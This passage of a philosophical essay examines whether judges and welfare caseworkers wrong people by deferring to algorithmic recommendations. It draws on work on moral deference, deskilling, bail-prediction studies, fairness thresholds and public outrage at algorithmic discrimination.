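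But the babysitter also took a risk, because the child might have climbed out of a window. If she had a monitor that always warned her of danger, it would be much less clear that she was negligent. The judge's software is like that monitor. Schuster and Lazar admit that people's intuitions about such cases may differ. Their example of friendship is harder to explain by risk. Someone who notices that his friend is depressed, but knows the friend doesn't want to talk about it, may pretend not to notice. He is a better friend than someone who hasn't noticed, even though they behave exactly alike. Judges aren't friends of the people they sentence, though, so the example supports a duty of attention in court only if a judge's role is enough like friendship in this respect.

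Susienka also complains that software would judge her by things like her postcode and her parents' actions, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This is the weakest part of her argument. A doctor who says that an operation works for nine in ten patients like you has told you something useful about your own prospects. Human judges generalise too, for instance when they assume that a man with a steady job is less likely to reoffend. A good judge might notice that this man is an exception, but the software in the imaginary court has already allowed for anything the judge would have noticed.

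### Weary, hostile and persuaded judges

If the wrong is that nobody bore the weight of the decision, it should disappear when a human judge decides in the ordinary way. But a tired judge might read the burglar's file properly, settle on 24 months without any software, and feel nothing. Susienka writes that deciding someone's fate "ought not leave us cold". If she means that the judge has to feel the gravity of the decision, then the tired judge fails, and so do many judges in busy courts. Perhaps they do wrong the people they sentence, but then software isn't the main problem.

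The weary judge passes if she only has to understand what 24 months in prison means and stand behind her decision. This reading is more plausible, because a surgeon who feels nothing at her thousandth operation doesn't disrespect the patient as long as she is paying attention. On this reading, the judge with the software failed the burglar by not thinking about the decision, rather than by not feeling anything.

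A harder case is a judge who despises burglars. He reads the file closely and is pleased by what two years in prison will do to this one. He would prefer to give him five, but he knows a higher court would reduce the sentence. He understands the decision and takes full responsibility for it, yet he doesn't respect the burglar at all. Understanding and responsibility therefore can't be enough, and the judge must also see the burglar as his moral equal. Susienka does say that recognition involves this, but appointing a human judge ensures only that the defendant gets someone capable of it.

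A defendant who expects a hostile judge might reasonably prefer the software. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts may want an AI judge, and she doesn't think anyone should prevent them from having one.

Now suppose the judge sees the recommendation of 24 months, reads the file, listens to the burglar, and concludes 24 months is right. She seems to have done everything Susienka asks, which is that a person endorse the sentence for this man, even if she didn't think of the number first. But Susienka doubts this would happen often. She expects psychological and institutional pressure would make judges reluctant to override the software, and that they would end up mainly as people to blame when it went wrong.

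The evidence from real courts is less gloomy. Kentucky's judges followed the bail recommendation less than half the time, so they were evidently willing to disagree with it. As with the caseworker, whether a judge who agrees has really considered the case depends on what she would have done if the screen had shown a different recommendation, such as five years.

### What defendants would give up to have a human judge

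Susienka's argument is about what courts owe defendants, so it matters how much defendants want it. Suppose the burglar can choose between 24 months from the software and 25 months from a judge who will consider his case with care and respect. He would probably choose the software. None of the research described so far gave defendants this choice. A researcher could vary the gap between the two sentences to find out how much extra time people would accept for a judge's consideration. The researcher should ask people who are facing prison, because others could easily overstate how much they would accept.

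Defendants could have a claim to a human judge even if most of them chose the software. Most people convicted of crimes in the United States pleaded guilty, often in return for a shorter sentence, and so gave up a jury trial, but they still had a right to one. People can also have a claim to something they don't value. Someone used to contempt may no longer mind it, but can still have a claim to respect. But if nearly every defendant would give up a human judge to get out of prison one day earlier, it would be hard to believe that withholding one seriously wronged them.

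Susienka's clearest evidence about public opinion is a 2021 poll about legislators, not courts. More than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. She interprets this as a sign that people mistrust each other, and thinks we should try to rebuild trust rather than accept the machines. She may be right about the cause, but the poll suggests that many people don't find the idea of an AI decision-maker insulting.

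She proposes a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She thinks these would probably involve people's liberty, health and relationships, but she wants public debate to settle which ones. She names Tasioulas and Huq as supporters of such a right, but Huq's 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, is largely sceptical of the idea and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The burglar in the imaginary court has already had such a machine decision, so it is hard to see what he could complain about under Huq's proposal.

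### Reasons the judge can't give

The burglar may have the simpler complaint that nobody can explain his sentence to him. Suppose he asks why he got 24 months when his cousin got 18 for something similar, or whether anyone considered that his mother depends on him. A judge who had read the file could say that she had thought about his mother and explain why that didn't change the sentence. The judge who read from the screen could at best print the software's explanation, and she couldn't tell him whether his objection to it was good.

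Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, think that giving reasons is central to a judge's standing. They distinguish the dignity that everyone has by being human, which no technology can reduce, from social dignity, which depends on a person's role and how well she performs it. AI can reduce judges' social dignity, for example if it is too opaque for them to justify their decisions. On this view, the judge in the imaginary court loses dignity, not the burglar.

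Susienka doesn't have to deny this. She claims that the judge fails to recognise the burglar's dignity, not that the burglar loses any of it. But the complaint about reasons has advantages over hers. It explains why the burglar would still have a grievance if the judge had felt the gravity of the occasion but couldn't answer his question. It is also easier to put right, because anyone who had studied the case could answer him, even after sentencing.

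### Decisions that go against the judge's own commitments

The judge may also have failed by her own standards, even if she wronged nobody. Karlan calls a decision authentic if it fits the ideals the person sincerely holds when she makes it, a definition he takes from the philosopher David Brink. He distinguishes authenticity from autonomy, because someone can freely choose to go against her own values. For example, a philosopher might become a corporate lawyer for the money while believing that she ought to teach.

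In one of Karlan's examples, a doctor called Dahlia has an unconscious patient and can't reach the family. A program for predicting patients' preferences predicts that this patient would want aggressive treatment. Dahlia follows the prediction and saves the patient's life, but when the patient wakes up, she says she would rather not have had the treatment. Karlan doesn't blame Dahlia, who had no other way of finding out. He still thinks that her decision was inauthentic, because she was deeply committed to respecting her patients' wishes, and that it makes sense for her to regret it.

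Dahlia got the wrong answer, so her case doesn't tell us about correct decisions. Karlan's example of Georgia is closer to the judge's case. Georgia is a graduate student choosing between philosophy and law school, and she wants to read a representative range of opinions first. She doesn't know that some law schools have paid a search engine to favour articles that recommend law. Everything she reads may be accurate, and law school may be the right choice for her, but she hasn't decided in the way she was committed to deciding.

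If the judge believes that she ought to consider every defendant herself, then reading out the sentence on the screen is inauthentic in the same way. But if she believes only that sentences should be fair and accurate, she has done what she thinks she should. Karlan's objection therefore applies to a conscientious judge who has a lapse but not to an indifferent one, so it can't fully explain what is wrong with the decision. It also fits this judge less well than it fits Georgia, because the judge knows that she hasn't read the file and nobody has misled her. Karlan mainly worries about people who can't tell that a tool conflicts with their values. He thinks this is most likely when the decision is complex, the software is opaque, the user knows little about it, and she leaves much of the work to it but still decides for herself.

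*Practical Wisdom* (Schwartz and Sharpe, 2011) tells the story of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge who felt this kind of conflict. A man who had lost his job and was afraid he couldn't feed his family robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and arranged for him to work during the day and return to jail at night. The prosecution appealed, a higher court insisted on the minimum, and Forer left the bench. She was bound by a rule rather than an algorithm, but sentencing software that she had to obey would have created the same conflict. Her story shows how much a good judge can mind losing her discretion. But she resigned because her judgment was intact, so the story doesn't show that losing discretion made it worse.

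### Whether moral judgment fades without practice

A judge who hands down a thousand correct sentences chosen by software might become worse at judging, though doing so once won't have that effect. The main argument for this comes from Aristotle, who thought that people acquire virtues by practising them. Someone becomes generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when. A judge presumably learns when to be merciful in much the same way. If software chooses the sentences for her, she gets less practice, and she may also become worse at decisions outside court, such as whether to forgive a brother who never repays his debts.

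Vallor, in *Moral deskilling and upskilling in a new machine age*, compares moral skills with those of the machinists and artisans whose knowledge lost its economic value when factories automated their work. But automation also led people to learn new skills in engineering and office jobs, and Vallor describes the effect of new technology on moral skill as ambiguous. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she warns that under present conditions automation may not eventually give people new and richer kinds of work in which to develop expertise, as it has in the past.

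Schuster and Lazar describe attention as a practical skill, like mending bicycles. People can do it well or badly, they learn it through practice, and their tools affect how they do it. A young child may stare at someone in a wheelchair, but an adult has usually learned from other people's reactions to notice what the person needs without making them feel stared at. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), which discusses Vallor's idea of moral attention, adds that someone with this skill can recognise when a situation calls for setting aside an ordinary rule, as Forer tried to do.

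The wheelchair example also shows a weakness in the argument as applied to judges. People learn from practice only if they find out how they did. The adult could see whether she had annoyed someone, but a judge seldom learns that a sentence was too harsh. A judge may therefore learn less about mercy from thirty years of sentencing without software than the argument assumes.

Software might even give judges more time to think about the cases that need it. Danaher discusses the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's claim that civilisation advances by letting us do more things without thinking about them. A judge who let the software handle thirty routine burglaries might spend the afternoon on one difficult case. Danaher also describes the writer Nicholas Carr's reply that relying on automation weakens the mind, leaving us less able to think about important things when they come up. Carr bases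 this on experiments in which people remembered information better when they had to work harder to learn it. These experiments are reasonable evidence about memory, but remembering information has little in common with knowing when to be merciful.

Most of the other evidence that people lose skills is also about technical skills, such as finding growths in the bowel. In the courts and agencies discussed earlier, the closest thing to evidence about moral skill suggests that people kept it. Virginia's judges remained lenient with young offenders after years of using risk scores, and call screeners in Allegheny County still asked whether an old conviction was relevant to how a family was living now. But many of these people had learned to decide without the software, so we can infer little from them about people who start work with it.

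Researchers could test this directly by planting morally important facts in case files, such as that a burglar confessed to protect a friend who was wrongly accused. They could count how many judges noticed each fact and changed the sentence because of it, before the court installed software and again a year later with the software switched off. They would also have to include new judges, some trained with the software and some without it. Most people would agree that a judge ought to notice such facts, even if they disagreed about how much to shorten the sentence.

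Judges' skill may still matter even if the software is always right, because it might be right only about what the law requires. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. The Fugitive Slave Act required American officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and software that applied it flawlessly would have sent every one of them back. Someone has to notice when a legally correct decision is wicked, and a person who has to look at the people affected is probably more likely to do so. Susienka similarly fears that citizens may lose their sense of responsibility for their society if they leave too many of its decisions to AI.

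### Credit for doing right on someone else's say-so

Philosophers disagree about whether there is something wrong with moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim on someone else's word, without seeing why it is true. Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, imagines Eleanor, who has begun to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says it is. Hills thinks Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it to anyone else or work out what to think about eating fish.

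McGrath (2009), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, points out that we rely on other people for most of what we know about geography or medicine, and nobody finds this odd. If there are moral facts, we might expect to learn them from other people in the same way, so she thinks our discomfort with Eleanor needs explaining. One explanation is that we want people to do the right thing for the right reasons, and someone who defers doesn't know those reasons.

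Deference affects moral worth, the credit a person deserves for acting rightly. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives a child the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. On a common modern view, people deserve credit when they act for the reasons that make the action right. A 24-month sentence is right because of things like what the burglar stole, how his victim suffered, and whether he is sorry. The judge acted on none of these reasons, so on this view she deserves little credit.

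But a person can deserve little credit without doing wrong. Schuster and Lazar say that someone who saves a drowning child only because she fears legal trouble still does the right thing, though she is less admirable than someone who acts out of concern. Similarly, the burglar can't complain that the judge failed to earn praise. Any complaint he has must be about something she owed him, such as attention or an explanation.

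In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that deferring can sometimes be right because it reduces the risk of wronging someone. Suppose a conscientious judge knows she tends to give burglars two months more than they deserve, and has tried and failed to correct for this. If she insists on deciding for herself, a burglar will probably spend two extra months in prison so that she can act on her own understanding. She would then seem to care more about her own moral record than about him.

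So the credit a judge deserves depends on why she defers, which someone watching in court couldn't tell. She deserves none for reading out 24 months because she wants to go home early. But if she does it because she has studied her past sentences and wants to protect the defendant from her own harshness, she deserves credit for her concern for him.

Enoch's argument is also easier to accept for some parts of a decision than for others. In the formula for detaining a defendant, p > W/(W + L), the probability p is a matter of fact, while W and L express how much the judge minds each kind of mistake. Taking p from reliable software is no more morally troubling than taking a diagnosis from a doctor. The judge defers on a moral question only if she also lets the software's designers choose W and L. A sentence such as 24 months depends on both factual and moral questions, including what the man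 deserves, so a judge who accepts the software's figure may not realise how much moral judgment she is taking from someone else.

### Obeying without understanding

In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira gives a more general defence of following guidance we don't understand. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands what justifies the guidance, from mere conformity, in which she only does as she is told. A child may stay away from a hot stove because she knows it would burn her, or only because her parents told her not to touch it. Either way, she doesn't get burnt. In the second case she is responding to her parents rather than to the heat, but this works because her parents were responding to the heat.

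Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, and thinks that most of us depend on it constantly. Patients follow medical advice they couldn't have worked out themselves. A bank manager may approve loans because an algorithm has classed the applicants as safe, even if nobody can explain how it did so. If the guidance reliably leads to a worthwhile result, mere conformity lets people achieve things they couldn't if they had to understand everything first. It also lets them learn, as when the child stays safe in the kitchen while she finds out why stoves are dangerous.

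Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second best. Someone who doesn't understand the guidance can't apply it well to new cases. If the bank manager noticed that the algorithm took customer reviews into account, he still wouldn't know how much they mattered, and he might start lending to every business with good reviews. But Ferreira doesn't think we give anything up by conforming, because we were already ignorant and the guidance lets us succeed despite that.

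That may be true of the child and the patient, but less clearly of the judge. The child can't yet understand burns and the patient can't realistically train as a doctor, but the judge could have read the file. If she would have reached the right sentence without the algorithm, she has given up an understanding she could easily have had. Ferreira's argument better fits a judge who would often have got the sentence wrong, like the one who is too harsh on burglars.

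The stove example also has no one in the defendant's position. The child who obeys her parents is protecting herself, so no one else has reason to feel slighted if she doesn't understand why. The judge, however, is deciding what will happen to another person. Ferreira asks whether following inscrutable guidance undermines the follower's agency. He could be right that it doesn't, and the defendant could still have a complaint.

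Some roles exist partly so that the person in them will understand. Ferreira concedes that mere conformity fails in education, because a student who only copies the right answers hasn't achieved what education is for. He adds that some philosophers have argued the same about legal judgments. If they are right, a judge who adopts a correct decision without considering the case hasn't done the part of her job that consists in judging.

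Judges do defer to other people, though. Ferreira describes research by the legal scholar Yoav Dotan on cases in which a court accepts another body's conclusion without examining its reasoning, sometimes because the court lacks the expertise to assess it. A judge doesn't have to repeat a laboratory's DNA test before relying on it, for example. An appeal court may also leave a sentence alone because the trial judge was in a better position to decide. But then the courts have divided the work of considering the man's case, and the trial judge has done it, whereas no person considers his case in the imaginary court.

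Whether it is wrong to leave a decision to software also depends on what the decision is for. Few drivers want a judge to consider their character before they get a parking fine, and software could probably issue most fines without wronging anyone. Prison is different, and courts' own procedures suggest that they treat it differently. Many courts let a defendant speak before the judge sentences him. This makes sense only if someone is supposed to listen, so the judge's job seems to include more than choosing the correct sentence.

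A judge who defers out of concern for the burglar can still listen to him. She can ask whether there is anything she should know, compare what he says with the recommendation, and tell him why she accepts it. This might take ten minutes, and his sentence would still be 24 months. She would have formed a view of his case in the process, so she would no longer be strictly deferring, although she might give the software's recommendation more weight than her own first impression.

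## Whether fairer results on average make up for the change in motives

Unlike the software used by the judge who sentenced the burglar, real software is wrong about many people. But it may be wrong about fewer people than the officials who use it, and its mistakes may be spread more evenly across groups. An office that adopts it could become fairer on average even as its officials read files less carefully and care less about what is in them. The improvement is a strong reason to use the software, but it may not excuse the way the officials use it.

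### What an algorithm might achieve in New York's bail courts

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of the possible improvement. They used the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train and test an algorithm that predicted defendants' behavior if released. The main results count only missed court dates as "crime", because New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. If judges had released the same share of defendants but chosen them by the algorithm's risk ranking, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, judges could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

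Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 working paper found that judges often misjudged which defendants were riskiest. They released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those they released missed court. Because the judges might have known the risk and thought that avoiding it didn't justify jail, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. Both saw similar defendants, since it was largely a matter of chance which judge was on duty. If judges ranked defendants correctly, a strict judge would jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases, but the extra people whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others had jailing rates 13 percentage points higher and 18.7% less crime. They could have had the same reduction in crime with jailing rates only 6.3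 points higher, if they had chosen the riskiest defendants.

The two headline figures are less certain, because they come from a simulation that releases some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have noticed something in court that the records leave out. The most pessimistic version of the simulation assumes that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have offended if released. This cuts the gains by about half, to roughly 14% less crime or 19% fewer people in jail.

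The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the algorithm, whereas Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation they were given less than half the time. Overrides could make the gains smaller or larger, depending on how good they were. Because the simulation compares judges who have no algorithm with judges who always follow it, it can't show how well a judge would do if she had the algorithm and also thought about each case.

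The racial makeup of the jail population depends on how people design the algorithm. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the people in jail under the judges' decisions and would have made up 90.1% under the basic algorithm. But the researchers could hold the numbers of Black and Hispanic people in jail to the judges' level with almost no loss, and stricter limits reduced the minority share while still reducing crime. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, point out that this kind of missing information also makes it hard to measure whether an algorithm discriminates, so a claim that an algorithm is fairer on average may be uncertain.

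### The motives that deference displaces

In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the legal scholar Sunstein explains the algorithm's advantage over judges by arguing that algorithms are less biased and not noisy at all. Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the case, as when a judge would release a defendant on Monday but jail the same defendant on Friday. Sunstein attributes judges' mistakes about high-risk defendants to "Current Offense Bias", which is giving too much weight to the current charge.

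Kleinberg and colleagues found good evidence of noise. They trained a second algorithm to predict which defendants judges would release, without telling it who had missed court, and then let it choose whom to release. It did much better than the judges it was imitating. It had apparently learned their usual practice but not the things that made them depart from it, which might include a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance. (Some departures may have been acts of mercy towards people with jobs or families, which the researchers' data did not record.)

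A real caseworker may dislike one group of claimants, favour people from her own village, or refuse more claims when she is tired, unlike the good decision-maker with whom the worry about deference began. When she defers to an algorithm, these influences stop affecting claimants, along with her good motives. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang) reports that Black defendants in its data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to pay money bail. This gap doesn't prove that judges were prejudiced, since the cases may have differed, but a Black defendant could reasonably be unsure how much personal attention he wants from a judge. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) observes that women who have experienced bias from people may turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral evaluation.

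Deferring to an algorithm may not make results fairer. Sunstein (2022) accepts in *Governing by Algorithm?* that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data or the outcome it predicts reflects discrimination. A caseworker who defers to it would then treat some claimants unfairly without disliking any of them. Still, claimants gain from the change if the software is less biased than the caseworkers' own decisions would be.

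### A thousand eligible applicants

Suppose 1,000 people who are entitled to disability benefit apply to the welfare office, 500 from each of two groups. The table shows how many the office wrongly refuses when caseworkers decide alone and when a reviewer defers to an algorithm.

| Who decides | Group A | Group B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 50 (10%) | 90 (18%) | 140 | 8 points |
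| Algorithm with a deferring reviewer | 40 (8%) | 45 (9%) | 85 | 1 point |

The office refuses 55 fewer people with the software, including 45 fewer from the group that used to do worse. This is a good reason not to go back to caseworkers alone. But 55 is a net figure, so some people may be worse off. If caseworkers alone would also have refused 50 of the 85 people refused with the software, 90 people get a benefit they would have been denied, and 35 lose one they would have been given.

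Suppose 25 of the 85 mistakes are obvious from the file. For example, the software refuses a man because the dates on his form and his doctor's letter don't match, but a note in the file explains that he changed clinics. An attentive reviewer would correct these 25 mistakes and leave the other 60.

When the man asks why the office refused him, it can tell him that it now wrongly refuses 85 people instead of 140. This explains why it bought the software, but not why nobody read his file. Similarly, a hospital can't answer a patient whose surgeon left a sponge inside her by saying that fewer of its patients die than last year. The office has a better answer for the other 60 people it wrongly refused, because a careful reader would have refused them too.

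Coglianese and Lai (2022) say in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that the question for public administration is "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". They use "human algorithms" to mean the ways people and agencies already make decisions. This question makes sense for an office that must choose one or the other, but the welfare office has three options. It can do without the software, use it with a reviewer who defers, or use it with a reviewer who reads the files. If we compare only the first two, we credit deference with an improvement that came from the software.

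The third option takes staff time. Suppose the software refuses 500 applications, including the 85, and each takes fifteen minutes to read. Reading them all would take 125 hours, or five hours for each of the 25 plain mistakes. That seems worthwhile if the benefit is what a disabled person lives on. If there were 5,000 refusals and still only 25 plain mistakes, finding each one would take 50 hours, and the office might have better uses for the time.

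Reviewers also make mistakes. The recruiters overruled many correct recommendations, and Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The office could let reviewers reverse refusals but not approvals. Then no entitled person would lose money because of a reviewer, although some people who weren't entitled would get it.

Correcting mistakes can also make the office look less fair. Suppose all 25 plain mistakes happen to be in group A. Correcting them leaves 15 wrong refusals in group A and 45 in group B, so the gap grows from 1 point to 6, though no entitled person is worse off. A manager who looked only at the gap might stop the reviews. But he would be right to investigate why it grew, because a prejudiced reviewer who searched hard for mistakes only in group A could produce a similar pattern.

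The third option may also be hard to sustain. The reviewer has to read 20 files to find each plain mistake, and the students in the flight simulator stopped looking at their gauges when the aid was usually right. If working with the software makes her care less about wrong refusals, the office will end up with the second option while believing it still has the third. In this example, 25 people would go without their benefit because her motives had changed.

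### Equal concern and equal indifference

The table measures fairness by the gap in wrong refusals. In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue instead that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes she produces for each group. Unequal concern shows in the decision thresholds she applies.

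In the threshold formula, W/(W + L), W is now the weight a caseworker puts on refusing someone who is entitled, and L is the weight she puts on paying someone who isn't. Suppose L = 2 for everyone, but W = 3 for group A and W = 2 for group B. Her threshold is then 0.60 for group A and 0.50 for group B. If there is a 0.55 chance that an applicant isn't entitled, she pays him if he belongs to group A and refuses him if he belongs to group B. On Babic and Johnson King's account, she is unfair because she minds wronging people in group B less. She would still be unfair if, by luck, she made the same share of mistakes about both groups. The caseworkers who wrongly refused 10% and 18% might have been fair if people in group B had less access to doctors who write clear letters.

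This account also raises the question of whether using the algorithm for New York would show equal concern for defendants. To limit the number of Black and Hispanic people in jail, one version ranked each group separately and stopped jailing people from those groups when it reached the limit. A Black defendant might go free with a score that would put a white defendant in jail. That looks like unequal concern unless police records exaggerate the risk of Black defendants. If they do, the same score doesn't represent the same risk, and equal concern may require different cutoffs.

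A reviewer who cares about nobody is as indifferent to group A as to group B, so she isn't unfair if fairness is only a matter of relative concern. The Robodebt manager whose targets gave no weight to wrong debts also had the same threshold, zero, for everyone. Most people would say that both officials do something wrong, and that the wrong has little to do with comparing groups.

Babic and Johnson King also draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we demand goodwill from other people and resent them when they don't show it, which can explain this wrong. The man who changed clinics can resent a reviewer who couldn't be bothered to open his file, and learning that she hadn't opened anyone else's wouldn't help. On this view, an official can be fair and still fail to show people the goodwill she owes them.

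We can't tell from a caseworker's threshold whether she has come to care less about every kind of mistake by the same proportion. Suppose she used to have W = 3 and L = 2, and after years with the software she cares a tenth as much about both. Her threshold was 3/5, or 0.60, and is now 0.3/0.5, which is also 0.60, so given the same estimates she makes the same decisions as before.

A caseworker who cares less about mistakes will check less. In the earlier example of when checking is worthwhile, the caseworker checked recommendations if more than 4% of them were wrong. If she values correcting a mistake a tenth as much, she checks only if more than 40% are wrong. An office that wants to know whether its staff have stopped caring should look at how much they check, after allowing for workload, as well as how strict they are.

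Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that comparisons between groups have distracted people from what institutions owe to everyone. One of his examples is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as high risk. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just without this gap. Defendants might still have been unable to understand or challenge their scores, and some people think it is wrong to jail anyone for a crime they might commit.

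He also discusses a Dutch system that accused people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no opportunity to appeal. The scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Spreading the false accusations more evenly would have done little for the people accused, who needed someone to look at their evidence, as do the 25 people in the welfare office.

### The case for judging by results

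Someone who judges institutions only by their results can accept much of this, because the 25 wrong refusals are themselves results. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) reports that Sunstein recommends governments use cost-benefit tests to decide where algorithms are worthwhile. Such a test could favour an attentive reviewer if five hours of the reviewer's time cost less than a wrong refusal.

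Such a person can also appeal to what applicants would choose. The software lowers the risk of a wrong refusal from 10% to 8% for people in group A, and from 18% to 9% for people in group B. Before knowing who will be refused, a sensible applicant from either group would choose indifferent caseworkers with the software over caring ones without it. The caseworkers' concern can't matter very much to applicants if they would all give it up for a lower risk of being wrongly refused.

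This is a strong argument for the software but not for deferring to it, because the same applicants would prefer an attentive reviewer, who lowers the average risk from 8.5% to 6%.

Deference is easier to defend when the office doesn't have time to do everything. Suppose using the 125 hours to help people fill in their forms would prevent 40 wrong refusals instead of 25. The office could then tell the man who changed clinics that nobody read his file because the staff were helping other people with equally strong claims. He might still feel wronged, and whether he should accept this explanation is perhaps the main disagreement between people who judge only by results and those who don't.

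Many people seem to judge decisions by more than their results. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when a decision could harm someone or limit their rights. People also objected to human employees trained to maximise outcomes, so their complaint isn't simply about machines. Popular opinion could be mistaken, but specialists are divided too. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a survey of 73 professors of ethics in which 27% favoured utilitarianism, the best-known theory that judges actions by their results.

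### The same mistake in many places

An average error rate counts ten mistakes about ten people the same as ten mistakes about one person. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that the difference matters. They think a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she has no general duty to applicants to pursue her own interests sensibly. Rejecting people because of their race is wrong for other reasons. The moral problem arises when many employers or lenders use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. A person whom the algorithm misjudges may lose a large share of his opportunities for no good reason.

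Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 1,000 wrong rejections, or one per person on average, however the mistakes are distributed. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a given person is rejected by all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same algorithm on the same information, they all reject the same 100 people and none of the other 900.

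Human mistakes are also related to one another. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues describe a large study in which researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names. Employers responded 50% more often to white-sounding names, such as Greg Baker, than to Black-sounding ones, such as Jamal Jones. A man called Jamal therefore already faced the same obstacle at many firms. Repeating mistakes counts against an algorithm only if its mistakes are more alike than those of the people it replaces.

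Creel and Hellman's argument partly conflicts with Sunstein's. If a tired caseworker wrongly refuses a man this year, a different caseworker may approve him next year. Software that misreads his dates will probably misread them again. Sunstein is right that noise is bad on average, but it gives people whom the usual practice misjudges another chance at a correct decision.

Creel and Hellman suggest making algorithms less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness. An attentive reviewer would also make decisions less uniform, but by correcting mistakes rather than moving them from one person to another. If reviewers everywhere defer, they all repeat the software's mistakes, so deference by a thousand officials may be worse than deference by one, even if each official's error rate is the same.

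### Less anger when an algorithm discriminates

Public anger helps make institutions correct their mistakes. Bigman and colleagues tested whether people are less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. In their main test, 804 people in the United States read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men, and the others read that an algorithm had. Outrage averaged 73.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the specialist gave the ratings and 61.1 when the algorithm did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

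The researchers had first tested 240 people and found no significant difference (p = 0.098). They then publicly registered a plan to enlarge the sample and did so. Adding participants after a non-significant result can produce false positives, but the finding held when they corrected for this. It also appeared in five other versions of the experiment, which covered race, age and gender discrimination and included one with 1,503 people in Britain.

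People weren't clearly more forgiving of the company itself. In another study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination.

| Who screened applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 |
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 |

Outrage rose less at the company with the algorithm, apparently because participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist. But they had been angrier at that company to begin with, and the difference in outrage between the companies afterwards was not statistically significant. When other participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54.4 against 59.7). Bigman and colleagues report that people were also less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

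Ignorance about software doesn't seem to explain the effect. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reports that across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. If anger depends on perceived prejudice, algorithms might sometimes cause more anger than humans do.

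In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) describe a more worrying effect. They found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, are less likely to see bias when an algorithm produces unequal results, because they expect algorithms to treat everyone equally. This made them less willing to act against possible discrimination and more likely to endorse stereotypes. If the software refuses more people from group B and everyone assumes it is neutral, some will conclude that people in group B are less deserving.

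People may be right to feel less angry when nobody meant any harm, but mistakes could last longer if fewer people complain. Amazon once developed an algorithm for screening CVs that penalised phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company, which says it never used the algorithm, dropped it amid outrage. If the welfare office's software had a similar fault and nobody was outraged, the fault might last for years, and the first year's average would not show this.

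On the other hand, Narayanan points out that bias is much easier to measure in one centralised system than in decisions scattered among many people. Campaigners might therefore discover the software's faults sooner than they would have discovered the caseworkers'. He also thinks people react more readily to discrimination than to equally serious procedural failures. If he is right, the 25 plain mistakes may cause little anger as long as they are spread evenly between the groups, even though they are the easiest to correct.

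People in the experiments rated imaginary companies, and a 12-point difference in their ratings is weak evidence of how many people would complain or protest. The experiments are better evidence that people judge discrimination by its motive than that algorithms will let institutions escape criticism.

### Three possible verdicts

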